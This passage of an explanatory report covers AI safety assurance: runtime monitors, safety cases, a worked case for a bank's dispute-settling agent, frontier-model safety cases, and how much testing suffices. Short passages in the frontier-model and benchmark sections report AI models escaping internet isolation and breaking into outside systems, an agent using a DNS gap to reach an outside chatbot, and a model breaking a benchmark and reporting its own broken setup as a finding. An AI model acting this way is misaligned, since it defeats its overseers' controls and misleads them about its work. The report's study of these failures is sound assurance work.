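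| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Published 2020, revised since | No fixed rule; the safety case must cover the product's whole life |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | In use | Assumes fixed software and repeatable tests |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Learned components in aircraft and air traffic systems, up to level C | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | Excluded from the first issue |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation AI that assists or works with people | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September | EASA's development process freezes the model before use |
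| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety equipment in general | In use | No provision; changes need fresh verification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in, around or in the making of safety functions | Published January 2024 | Sets no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | As TR 5469, with requirements | In development; Part 3 a committee draft in April | No final rule yet |

### Limiting the learned part with a monitor

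Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone. Engineers usually accept that the component will sometimes fail and add a monitor, a simpler system that steps in when danger approaches. If the monitor is conventional software, they can specify, trace and test it under the older standards.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are inside the operating domain, a behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs against fixed limits, and a health monitor checks the model's internal state for signs of uncertainty. The health monitor relies on the component it is supposed to check. Adelard warns against reading a model's confidence value as a probability, because a detector that reports 90% confidence may be right far less than 90% of the time. Environment monitors have a similar problem when the conditions are hard to measure. Software that detects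 whether a scene is unlike the training data has to learn from those same data, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.

One established design, the Simplex architecture, has two controllers. A neural network drives the machine most of the time, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the monitor detects trouble. The monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover. Suppose that controller takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance at speed *v*, in metres per second, is then

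0.5*v* + *v*²/16

The car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 62 metres from 100. If the monitor's radar reliably finds obstacles only within 40 metres, the car can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Capping its speed at 75 kilometres an hour would cut the stopping distance to about 38 metres, which is within the radar's range.

Even at 50, this monitor may not save the child at the kerb. Radar might register an object there but can't distinguish a child about to step out from a post. If the monitor braked for every such object, the car would hardly move, but if it ignored them all, it would miss the child, just like the detector. A conventional monitor that could reliably recognise children would make the neural network unnecessary.

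Monitors work best when a simple instrument can measure the danger and a simple action removes it, as with the furnace's thermostat or a fence around a robot. They also work when conventional software can check an answer that it couldn't have produced. An AI system might propose a hundred plant designs, 99 of them useless, and still be worth using if a trusted simulation can pick out the good one. Adelard adds that safe limits don't justify using AI, since a random number generator kept within the same limits would be equally safe.

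Some systems have no simple safe action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash. Cooling pumps may have to keep running to prevent an accident. Locking the door is the safe choice for an access system unless people need to escape a fire. Agents that plan long sequences of actions are also hard to monitor. Because nobody can list the correct sequences, a monitor may recognise a bad plan only after it has led to an unsafe state.

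In such cases the designer often hands control to a person. Adelard warns that this person can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of noticing. A better choice is a reduced mode that keeps the machine going, such as the shuttle's low-speed mode. If no such mode exists, it is safest to keep AI out of the function, as the aviation committee has done for levels A and B.

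The bank's payment system already acts as a behaviour monitor when it blocks refunds above $500. It could also check the ledger and block a second refund for the same purchase. It can't catch a wrongful refund of $40, because the bank gave the agent the job of deciding whether the customer deserves the money.

### Do process standards only certify paperwork?

A company can follow every step of a standard, file every record, and still sell a detector that misses children. This is a serious objection to process standards for AI. Such standards gained authority in conventional software because each stage of development exposes errors from the stage before. Adelard doubts that this holds for learned components, because no reviewer can check a model's parameters against its intended behaviour.

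Defenders of process standards reply that testing can't find every rare failure either. They are right, and AI strengthens their point. If a conventional controller brakes for anything closer than 20 metres, an engineer can test it at 19.9 and 20.1 metres and reasonably infer how it behaves at other distances. A neural network may handle two pictures correctly and fail on one that lies between them. Engineers can't test every possible picture, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

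A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all inputs at once. Marabou, a tool from Stanford and the Hebrew University, produced proof certificates for 113 of 180 benchmark problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. That system's inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly which inputs the proof covers. For a system that uses camera images, they can prove that slight changes to one photograph won't alter the output, but they can't define the set of all photographs that contain a child.

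Process evidence is most valuable where it protects the tests. If some of a detector's test pictures slip into its training set, the detector will score well on pictures it has already seen, and rerunning the test will only repeat the good score. Records of where each picture came from and who had access to it can expose the mistake. Records also show whether the model on sale is the one that passed. They can't show how often it fails, so a process certificate should never replace a measured failure rate.

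No standard in the table covers card disputes, but the bank can apply the same division of labour. It should ask the supplier to prove that it kept the test disputes out of the training data and ran the full set of tests on each update. The bank should hold its own payment limits to the stricter standards used for conventional software, tracing and testing every rule, because those limits must still work when the agent fails.

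## Building a safety case

Hawkins and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. British nuclear and military authorities asked for safety cases long before anyone wrote one for AI, and UL 4600 now requires one for autonomous products.

Test results alone do not make a safety case. Suppose the supplier reports that its agent decided 30,000 old disputes with two mistakes. The bank still doesn't know whether those disputes resemble next year's, who decided what counted as a mistake, or whether the answers were in the agent's training data. Whoever writes the safety case has to address each of these questions or admit that they can't.

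### Claims, arguments and evidence

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, a claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument connects the evidence to a single top claim in steps, each of which supports a "parent" claim with narrower claims or with evidence. A case also needs context, which sets the conditions and definitions under which a claim holds, and assumptions, which the author accepts without proof.

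Many industries draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each part its own shape. A small case for the thermostat that guards an AI-controlled furnace might contain the following.

| Part | Shape | In the furnace case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The furnace will not overheat |
| Strategy (how the argument proceeds) | Parallelogram | Take each way heat could build up in turn |
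| Context | Rounded rectangle | Steel furnaces run at up to 1,200°C |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Staff do not bypass the thermostat |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a cut-off at 1,250°C leaves enough margin |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Records of 500 cut-off tests |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context and assumptions. A diamond beneath a goal means that the author hasn't finished that branch. A small black square marks an "assurance claim point", where the author must argue separately that something in the diagram is good enough. The list of ways the furnace can overheat needs one, because dealing with every hazard on the list doesn't rule out hazards missing from it. Hawkins and colleagues use these squares heavily for autonomous systems, where most of the uncertainty lies in such lists and descriptions.

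The notation makes a missing branch easy to see, but it doesn't prevent bad inferences. Anyone can draw an arrow from "500 tests" to "will not overheat", even if the tests don't support that conclusion.

### The York method

The University of York publishes two complementary guides. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, and SACE covers the whole machine that contains it. Both supply argument patterns, which are ready-made arguments with blanks for a project's details.

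AMLAS has six stages. Engineers begin with scoping, which produces a list of the car's safety requirements that the detector must help to meet. They turn these into measurable requirements for the model, such as finding a child at a given distance. Data management then produces a specification for the data, a log of how the team collected them, and three separate sets of pictures for training, the developers' own tests and verification. Model learning produces the trained model and a record of the choices behind it. In verification, testers run the model on the pictures its developers have not used and write up the results. Deployment produces test results for the model installed in the car and a log of the errors it makes there. The team also fills in an argument pattern at every stage, so the detector's part of the safety case is written by the end.

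SACE has eight stages. The right-hand column follows one of the bank's hazards through them.

| SACE stage | What it produces | For the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Descriptions of the system's abilities, domain and typical scenarios | The agent may refund purchases of up to $500 |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A list of situations in which its decisions could do harm | It refunds a customer whose parcel arrived |
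| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for acting safely in those situations | Wait for the merchant's reply or the reply deadline |
| 4. Safety requirements | The same rules as requirements on the system | No refund without a logged reply or a missed deadline |
| 5. Design | A design at each level of detail, with reasons | The payment system checks the log, not the agent |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Ways the design could fail, with remedies | The log goes down, so refunds stop |
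| 7. Operation outside the domain | A way to recognise the boundary, and a plan for crossing it | A clerk takes the case |
| 8. Verification | A test strategy, tests and results | Replay disputes with late, missing and contradictory replies |

At the top level, a SACE argument makes two claims, that the system is safe inside its domain and that it remains safe outside it. The author therefore can't dismiss a difficult scenario as out of scope. At lower levels, the author must either show evidence that the design meets a requirement or pass the requirement on to a more detailed level of design, where the same choice arises.

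York issued version 1.1 in July 2026. It mostly revises the verification stage, which now has a new argument pattern and new names and descriptions for its documents. A supplier whose case follows the 2022 edition should update the verification part of the case first.

SACE relies on someone else to define "sufficiently safe", and it covers a system only until it goes into service. It also focuses on a single system. Hawkins and colleagues consider how that system interacts with others, but they don't explicitly cover the extra problems that arise when several autonomous systems work together. A bank that followed all eight stages would still need other evidence about what happens when its agent and a merchant's agent negotiate a refund.

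### Writing the doubts into the case

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence for it might not count. Suppose a witness tells a court that a traffic light was green. A camera recording of a red light contradicts the witness. A medical record showing that the witness can't tell red from green doesn't show what colour the light was, but it removes the reason to believe it was green. Safety cases face both kinds of defeater, and the kind that only weakens the evidence is easier to overlook.

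Bloomfield and Rushby build their approach, Assurance 2.0, around such doubts. They want a strong case to rest on established theories, to survive examination by argument and counter-argument, and to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would overturn it. An author writes each doubt into the case and attaches it to the claim or step it threatens. If evidence refutes the doubt, both the doubt and the answer stay in the case so that a later reviewer can judge the answer. If the doubt holds, the author has to change the system, find better evidence or make a weaker claim. The author lists doubts that are neither proved nor refuted as residual, and a person with the authority to accept the risk decides whether to do so.

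Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks, and each is a place to look for doubts. The tasks are to check that the specification matches the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything in the system that no requirement called for is harmless. Their example for the third task is a software library that engineers install for its trigonometry but that contains many other functions. An agent built on a language model is a far more extreme case. The bank wants the agent to decide disputes, but the model can also write computer code, give legal advice or promise a customer a loan.

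### A small case for the bank's agent

The bank's top claim is that the agent is fit to settle card disputes within its operating domain. The context includes that domain and a definition of "fit" taken from the targets the bank has already set. Three sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent makes at most 1 wrongful settlement in 10,000, and serves no sizeable group worse than a competent clerk would | Results on past disputes that the agent has not seen, in total and by group; records of who had access to them |
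| No flaw in the agent can cost more than $3 million in refunds before staff stop it | Tests of every payment rule, including the $1 million daily limit; a timed drill with staged fraud |
| Disputes outside the domain reach a clerk before the card scheme's deadline | A trial with ineligible disputes mixed in; staffing figures |

The sub-claim about the $3 million limit holds even if the agent behaves as badly as possible, because it depends only on the payment system and the staff. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "dependability perspective" for this approach of surrounding the AI with simpler parts and trusting the AI itself as little as possible. The sub-claim about wrongful settlements does depend on trusting the agent, so a reviewer with limited time should start there.

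A reviewer might first suspect that the supplier trained the agent on the test disputes. The bank refutes this by repeating the test with disputes that customers filed after the supplier froze the model and showing that the score hardly changes.

The reviewer then asks who decided the right answers. The bank's clerks did, and if they wrongly settle 200 disputes in a million, the answer key is wrong twice as often as the agent is allowed to be. Senior clerks therefore re-examine every dispute on which the agent and the key disagree. This catches errors in the key that count against the agent, but misses disputes where the clerk and the agent made the same mistake. To look for those, the bank has senior clerks decide a random sample of the agreed cases from scratch, and it records any remaining uncertainty as a residual doubt.

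The reviewer's next doubt proves justified. Customers who complain of damaged goods send photographs, and most of the test disputes date from before convincing fakes were easy to make. The reviewer submits 200 AI-generated pictures of broken crockery and torn clothes, and the agent grants refunds for 60 of them. The target allows 100 wrongful settlements a year, and at a 30% success rate, about 330 forged claims would reach that limit. If the bank receives 150,000 damaged-goods complaints a year, that is only about one complaint in 450.

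The bank narrows the operating domain rather than having the supplier train the agent to spot fakes, because the forgers' tools would keep improving too. The agent now takes only complaints of duplicate charges and missing parcels, which it decides using the bank's ledger and the carrier's records, and it never sees customers' photographs. Ordinary software can enforce this boundary because customers choose the type of complaint from a list.

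This repair undermines another part of the case. It gives clerks another 150,000 disputes a year, raising their load from about 80 each working day to about 680, so the staffing figures no longer support the claim that clerks will meet the deadlines. The bank has to hire more people or delay the launch. If it had kept its claims in separate reports, it might not have noticed the connection until clerks began missing deadlines.

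### What confidence can mean

Reviewers often want to put a number on how strong a case is. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability. If engineers are 95% confident that their assurance work succeeded, they estimate a 5% chance that the system still contains faults. Because this is a judgement, two careful reviewers can reasonably give different numbers.

Confidence in a claim is not the system's success rate. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that the agent makes 1 wrongful settlement in 10,000, and believe that if they are mistaken the true rate is 1 in 100. The number they should expect in a million disputes is

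0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595

That is nearly six times the target, and most of it comes from the small chance that the case is wrong. Reducing that chance would help the bank more than slightly improving the agent would.

Doubts about individual sub-claims also add up. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of three sub-claims, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%. With ten sub-claims, it could be as low as 50%. These calculations leave out hazards nobody thought of, so they are better for finding the weakest branch of a case than for giving the board an overall score.

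Engineers can test a conventional system less if they have strong confidence in it before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may not apply to systems with learned components, because the confidence must rest on good reasons for believing that the system works, and nobody can yet give such reasons for a large neural network.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have only recently taken up safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about them as nascent. Safety cases for frontier models are difficult because the models have no single job, so developers focus their arguments on catastrophic harms that a model might cause or help someone else to cause.

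*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists objectives, arguments, evidence and scope as the parts of a safety case, and describes how the argument has to change as models improve. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it can't cause a given harm. For models with much more dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue either that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause it.

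OpenAI can no longer make the easiest of these arguments, at least for computer intrusion. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

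OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Staff then use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The safety case at this stage depends much more on alignment. Public release exposes the model to users who will try to misuse it, and OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models.

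The same model therefore needs a new argument at each stage. Evidence that it could not escape from a sealed research environment is almost useless for predicting how it will behave once it has access to the company's code.

An incident on 20 September shows how a defeater works. An agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. This disproved any claim that training ran without internet access. The claim that monitoring would catch a breach was better supported, since the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the job ran for hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

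According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. That rule could work without safety cases, because a failed test can block a release without a written safety argument. A model that passes every test but whose safety case has a gap in its argument would be a real trial of safety cases.

### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead. The main criticism of safety cases is that these writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect whatever supports it. The standard example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

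On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot duct, a danger present in the design for decades. The Nimrod had a safety case, and preparing it had been the best opportunity to find the flaw. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise that left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project team treated it as complete.

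A bank can fall into the same habit. Once it has signed the contract and let its clerks go, its managers will find two mistakes in 30,000 disputes more reassuring than they would have when they were choosing a supplier.

Defenders of safety cases usually recommend that an independent reviewer challenge each case. That reviewer needs time, access and a willingness to raise unwelcome objections, as well as a separate employer. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do the job properly.

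Recording doubts explicitly, as in Assurance 2.0, makes it harder for an unresolved hazard to go unnoticed. But the people writing the case still choose which doubts to record, and they can fill it with weak ones they know how to answer. A buyer should ask whether any recorded doubt has ever proved justified and what changed as a result.

A more demanding remedy is to have someone write the case for rejection. OpenAI's September guidelines include a version of this, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then each veto the training run. If a new problem later undermines the case, staff must start a plan to pause every affected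 run.

The dissenter is still an employee, which is a serious weakness. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny breaking company rules and write that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side of a dispute, but whoever is right, a dissent report is worth little if its author expects to be punished for writing it. That is one reason to want outside review of developers as well.

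The bank can arrange this more easily than a frontier developer, because it doesn't build the agent and can buy another. Before signing the contract, it should appoint someone to write the case for rejection, pay that person the same whatever the outcome, and send the report straight to the board's risk committee. Someone assigned to stop the purchase would have had a good reason to try the forged photographs.

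## How much testing is enough

The bank's safety case depends on the claim that its agent makes at most 1 wrongful settlement in 10,000 disputes. The supplier's two mistakes in 30,000 disputes are a rate of about 0.67 in 10,000, which is below that limit, but an agent that misses the target could also get this result by luck. The bank therefore needs to know how many cases would make luck an unlikely explanation.

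### The rule of three

Suppose the agent settles each dispute wrongly with probability *p*, and that one mistake makes another no more likely. It gets a single dispute right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* disputes in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank wants *n* large enough that an agent worse than the target would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It therefore solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

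Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent handles *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that its agent meets a target of 1 failure in 10,000 cases, the bank needs about 30,000 test cases with no failures, and more if the agent makes any mistakes.

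| Wrongful settlements in the test | Cases needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

Two mistakes in 30,000 disputes put the upper bound on the supplier's error rate at 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the target. The supplier's record is therefore less than half as long as it should be.

Requiring an agent to settle 30,000 disputes without a mistake also often fails good agents. An agent that wrongly settles 1 dispute in 10,000 would fail 95% of the time, but one with a fifth of that error rate would still fail 45% of the time. If the bank instead tests 77,500 disputes and allows up to three mistakes, the better agent passes 93% of the time, and the protection against a bad agent is the same. The bank has to choose the number of cases before it starts, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass bad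 agents more than 5% of the time.

The bank also promised that no sizeable group of customers would fare worse than they would with a competent clerk, who wrongly settles 2 disputes in 10,000. Customers who write in imperfect English file about 5% of disputes, so a random sample of 30,000 contains only about 1,500 of theirs. If the agent handles all 1,500 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is 3/1,500, or 20 in 10,000, which is ten times the clerk's rate. To bring the bound down to the clerk's rate, the bank needs about 15,000 cases from this group, all handled correctly, and has to seek them out.

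### Cases that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but real disputes come in clusters. Suppose the 30,000 test cases involve 1,000 merchants with 30 disputes each. Disputes with the same merchant share a carrier and a style of receipt, so an agent that misreads one of that merchant's receipts will probably misread others.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when cases in a group are unrelated and 1 when they all succeed or fail together. As an approximation, they divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 30,000 cases then count as about 7,700 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.9 in 10,000.

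To make up for this, the bank could test 117,000 disputes from similar groups, or choose 30,000 disputes that each involve a different merchant. It should be especially careful with test cases that the supplier generated. If software produced all 30,000 by changing the names and amounts in 300 templates, the correlation could be close to 1, and a run with no failures might show only that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

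### The record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to cars. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven itself about 1.3 million miles.

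Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars really caused 20% fewer deaths, a company would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

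Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

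The result therefore depends on whether the human crash rate is a fair comparison. Waymo calculates that rate from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It then raises the rate because people don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every alleged injury to the federal road safety regulator. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

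*Rise of the machines* (2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), addressed the mismatch by filtering the reported crashes instead. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the narrative of each one and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
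| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human rate in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The close agreement on the reduction is partly a coincidence, because the two human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gave most weight to the busy streets its taxis use. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes in the San Francisco area. The conclusion that Waymo had fewer injury crashes is fairly secure because two such different methods support it, although Teoh and colleagues had only 14 injury crashes and took the mileage from Waymo.

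Outside researchers have raised other objections. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineer Henry Liu says that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, so its record isn't comparable with ordinary driving. His objection is fair, because the safety claim covers only the streets Waymo uses. None of its cities gets much snow, for example, so the figures don't measure how safely it drives in snow.

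Another objection is that Waymo's cars travel around half their miles in California empty, with nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues agree that this lowers the injury rate. But empty miles can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not a car has passengers, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

The objection that Waymo adds together miles from many software versions is harder to answer. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that its analysis measures the fleet's effect so far, and that it judges each new release separately through its safety case. Both positions are reasonable, but they mean that the 82% figure describes past performance and can't by itself justify a new release.

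Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The 2013 human rate implies about three deaths over 271 million miles. Zipper reports that Waymo cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though the company wasn't directly responsible for either. Even if there have been none since, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human death rate.

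Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, concluded the opposite from the same two crashes, that Waymo's death rate is higher than the average American driver's. Two crashes are too few to support this. His calculation also treats Waymo differently from other cars. When two ordinary cars collide and someone dies, the national rate divides that one death by the miles of both cars, but he divides the whole death by Waymo's miles alone. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need about 2 billion miles.

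Injuries can stand in for deaths only if the two fall together, and they might not. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make a given crash more deadly. The bank might likewise count minor errors, such as misread dates, because they are more common than wrongful settlements, but those counts are useful only if it knows how often a misread date leads to a wrong decision.

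Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the federal data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Likewise, if a supplier tells the bank how many mistakes its agent has made but not how many disputes the agent has settled, the bank can't calculate the agent's error rate.

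### Rates too low to test

It is impractical to show by testing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. By the rule of three, an engineer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft flying continuously, the test would still take 342 years.

Engineers can sometimes support a claim of one accident per billion hours by testing parts separately. If an accident requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, each system can fail as often as about once in 32,000 hours. Running 100 copies of each for roughly 40 days without a failure could demonstrate that rate. But the combined figure holds only if the two systems fail independently, which those tests don't measure. Two learned models with similar training data may well fail on the same input, even when different companies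 built them.

### Evidence that counting can't supply

Most ordinary cases are easy, so a random test consists mostly of easy cases. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, makes this point about ships, drones and robots, whose failures tend to come from unusual combinations of conditions.

Simulation lets testers produce those conditions on demand. Suppose the carrier's records contradict each other in 1 missing-parcel dispute in 500. The bank would have to wait for 2.5 million missing-parcel disputes to collect 5,000 with contradictory records, but it can simulate that many in a day. If the agent decides 1% of them wrongly, those errors add 1/500 × 1/100 to its overall failure rate, or 0.2 in 10,000, which is a fifth of what the target allows. This calculation depends on the accuracy of the 1 in 500 figure, and it leaves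 out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however dangerous.

Waymo hadn't driven enough real miles to measure how well its software prevents deaths, so it used simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about how the software handles human mistakes, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only a computer would cause.

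In shadow running, the agent receives live disputes and records what it would do, while clerks make the actual decisions. The bank handles enough disputes to collect 30,000 in about two weeks, all of them too recent to be in the training data. Checking the answers takes longer, because senior clerks again have to review every disagreement. Shadow running also tests only the agent's first action in each dispute. If the agent would have asked the merchant for a receipt, nobody finds out what the merchant would have sent.

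A staged trial shows those reactions. The bank lets the agent settle a small share of disputes for real and raises the share only if the results are good. Kalra and Paddock thought pilot studies might be an essential step before wide use of driverless cars, because some uncertainty would remain after every other test. The trial limits the harm from a bad agent, but it is a slow way to measure a low failure rate. If the agent settled 1% of disputes, the bank would need more than three years to accumulate 30,000 cases. It makes sense to measure the failure rate mostly through shadow running and use the trial to look for surprises, such as customers who learn which words get a refund.

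Adversarial testers try to make the agent fail, as the reviewer did with the forged photographs. This can expose a weakness that years of honest complaints would not reveal. The testers' success rate doesn't show how often the agent fails in normal use, because they deliberately choose hard cases. If they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled they were and how long they tried.

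Formal verification can prove a result for a whole range of inputs, whereas testing checks one example at a time. Suppose an artificial neuron calculates 2*x* − *y*, where *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *y* anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A verification tool carries such ranges through the whole network. If the final range stays on the "pedestrian" side of the threshold, the network answers "pedestrian" for every input in the starting range, including those no tester would have tried.

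The calculated ranges grow wider at each layer, until the tool can't determine which side of the threshold the answer is on. It then has to divide the problem into smaller pieces, and each neuron it divides on can double the number of pieces. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that engineers checked with Marabou each have only 300 neurons and about 13,000 learned numbers. In 2026, tools can handle some image networks with millions of learned numbers, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether slight changes to one photograph alter the answer. The language models behind AI agents can have hundreds of billions of learned numbers.

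Nobody can write a formula that defines which customers deserve a refund, so faster tools wouldn't solve the bank's problem. But the bank can use formal methods on its payment system, which is conventional software with a short list of rules. A proof that no sequence of requests can make the system pay out more than $1 million in a day would hold whatever the agent did.

### How a good result can mislead

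When test cases leak into an agent's training data, the test is effectively smaller than it looks. If the agent saw 27,000 of the 30,000 disputes in training and remembers the answers, a run without errors is evidence from only the other 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000.

Testing many versions has a similar effect. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of an agent, each of which wrongly settles 1 dispute in 10,000, and gives each a fresh test of 30,000 cases. Any one version has a 5% chance of making no errors, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will make none. If the supplier shows the bank only that version's result, the bank will think it has found an exceptional agent. The bank should ask how many versions the supplier tested, then run its own test on the one it is offered.

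Public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have further problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has started to review them. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that the group had verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An earlier issue reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which was based on a board game (Stewart, 2026).

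Even a sound benchmark may test something easier than the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet the staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

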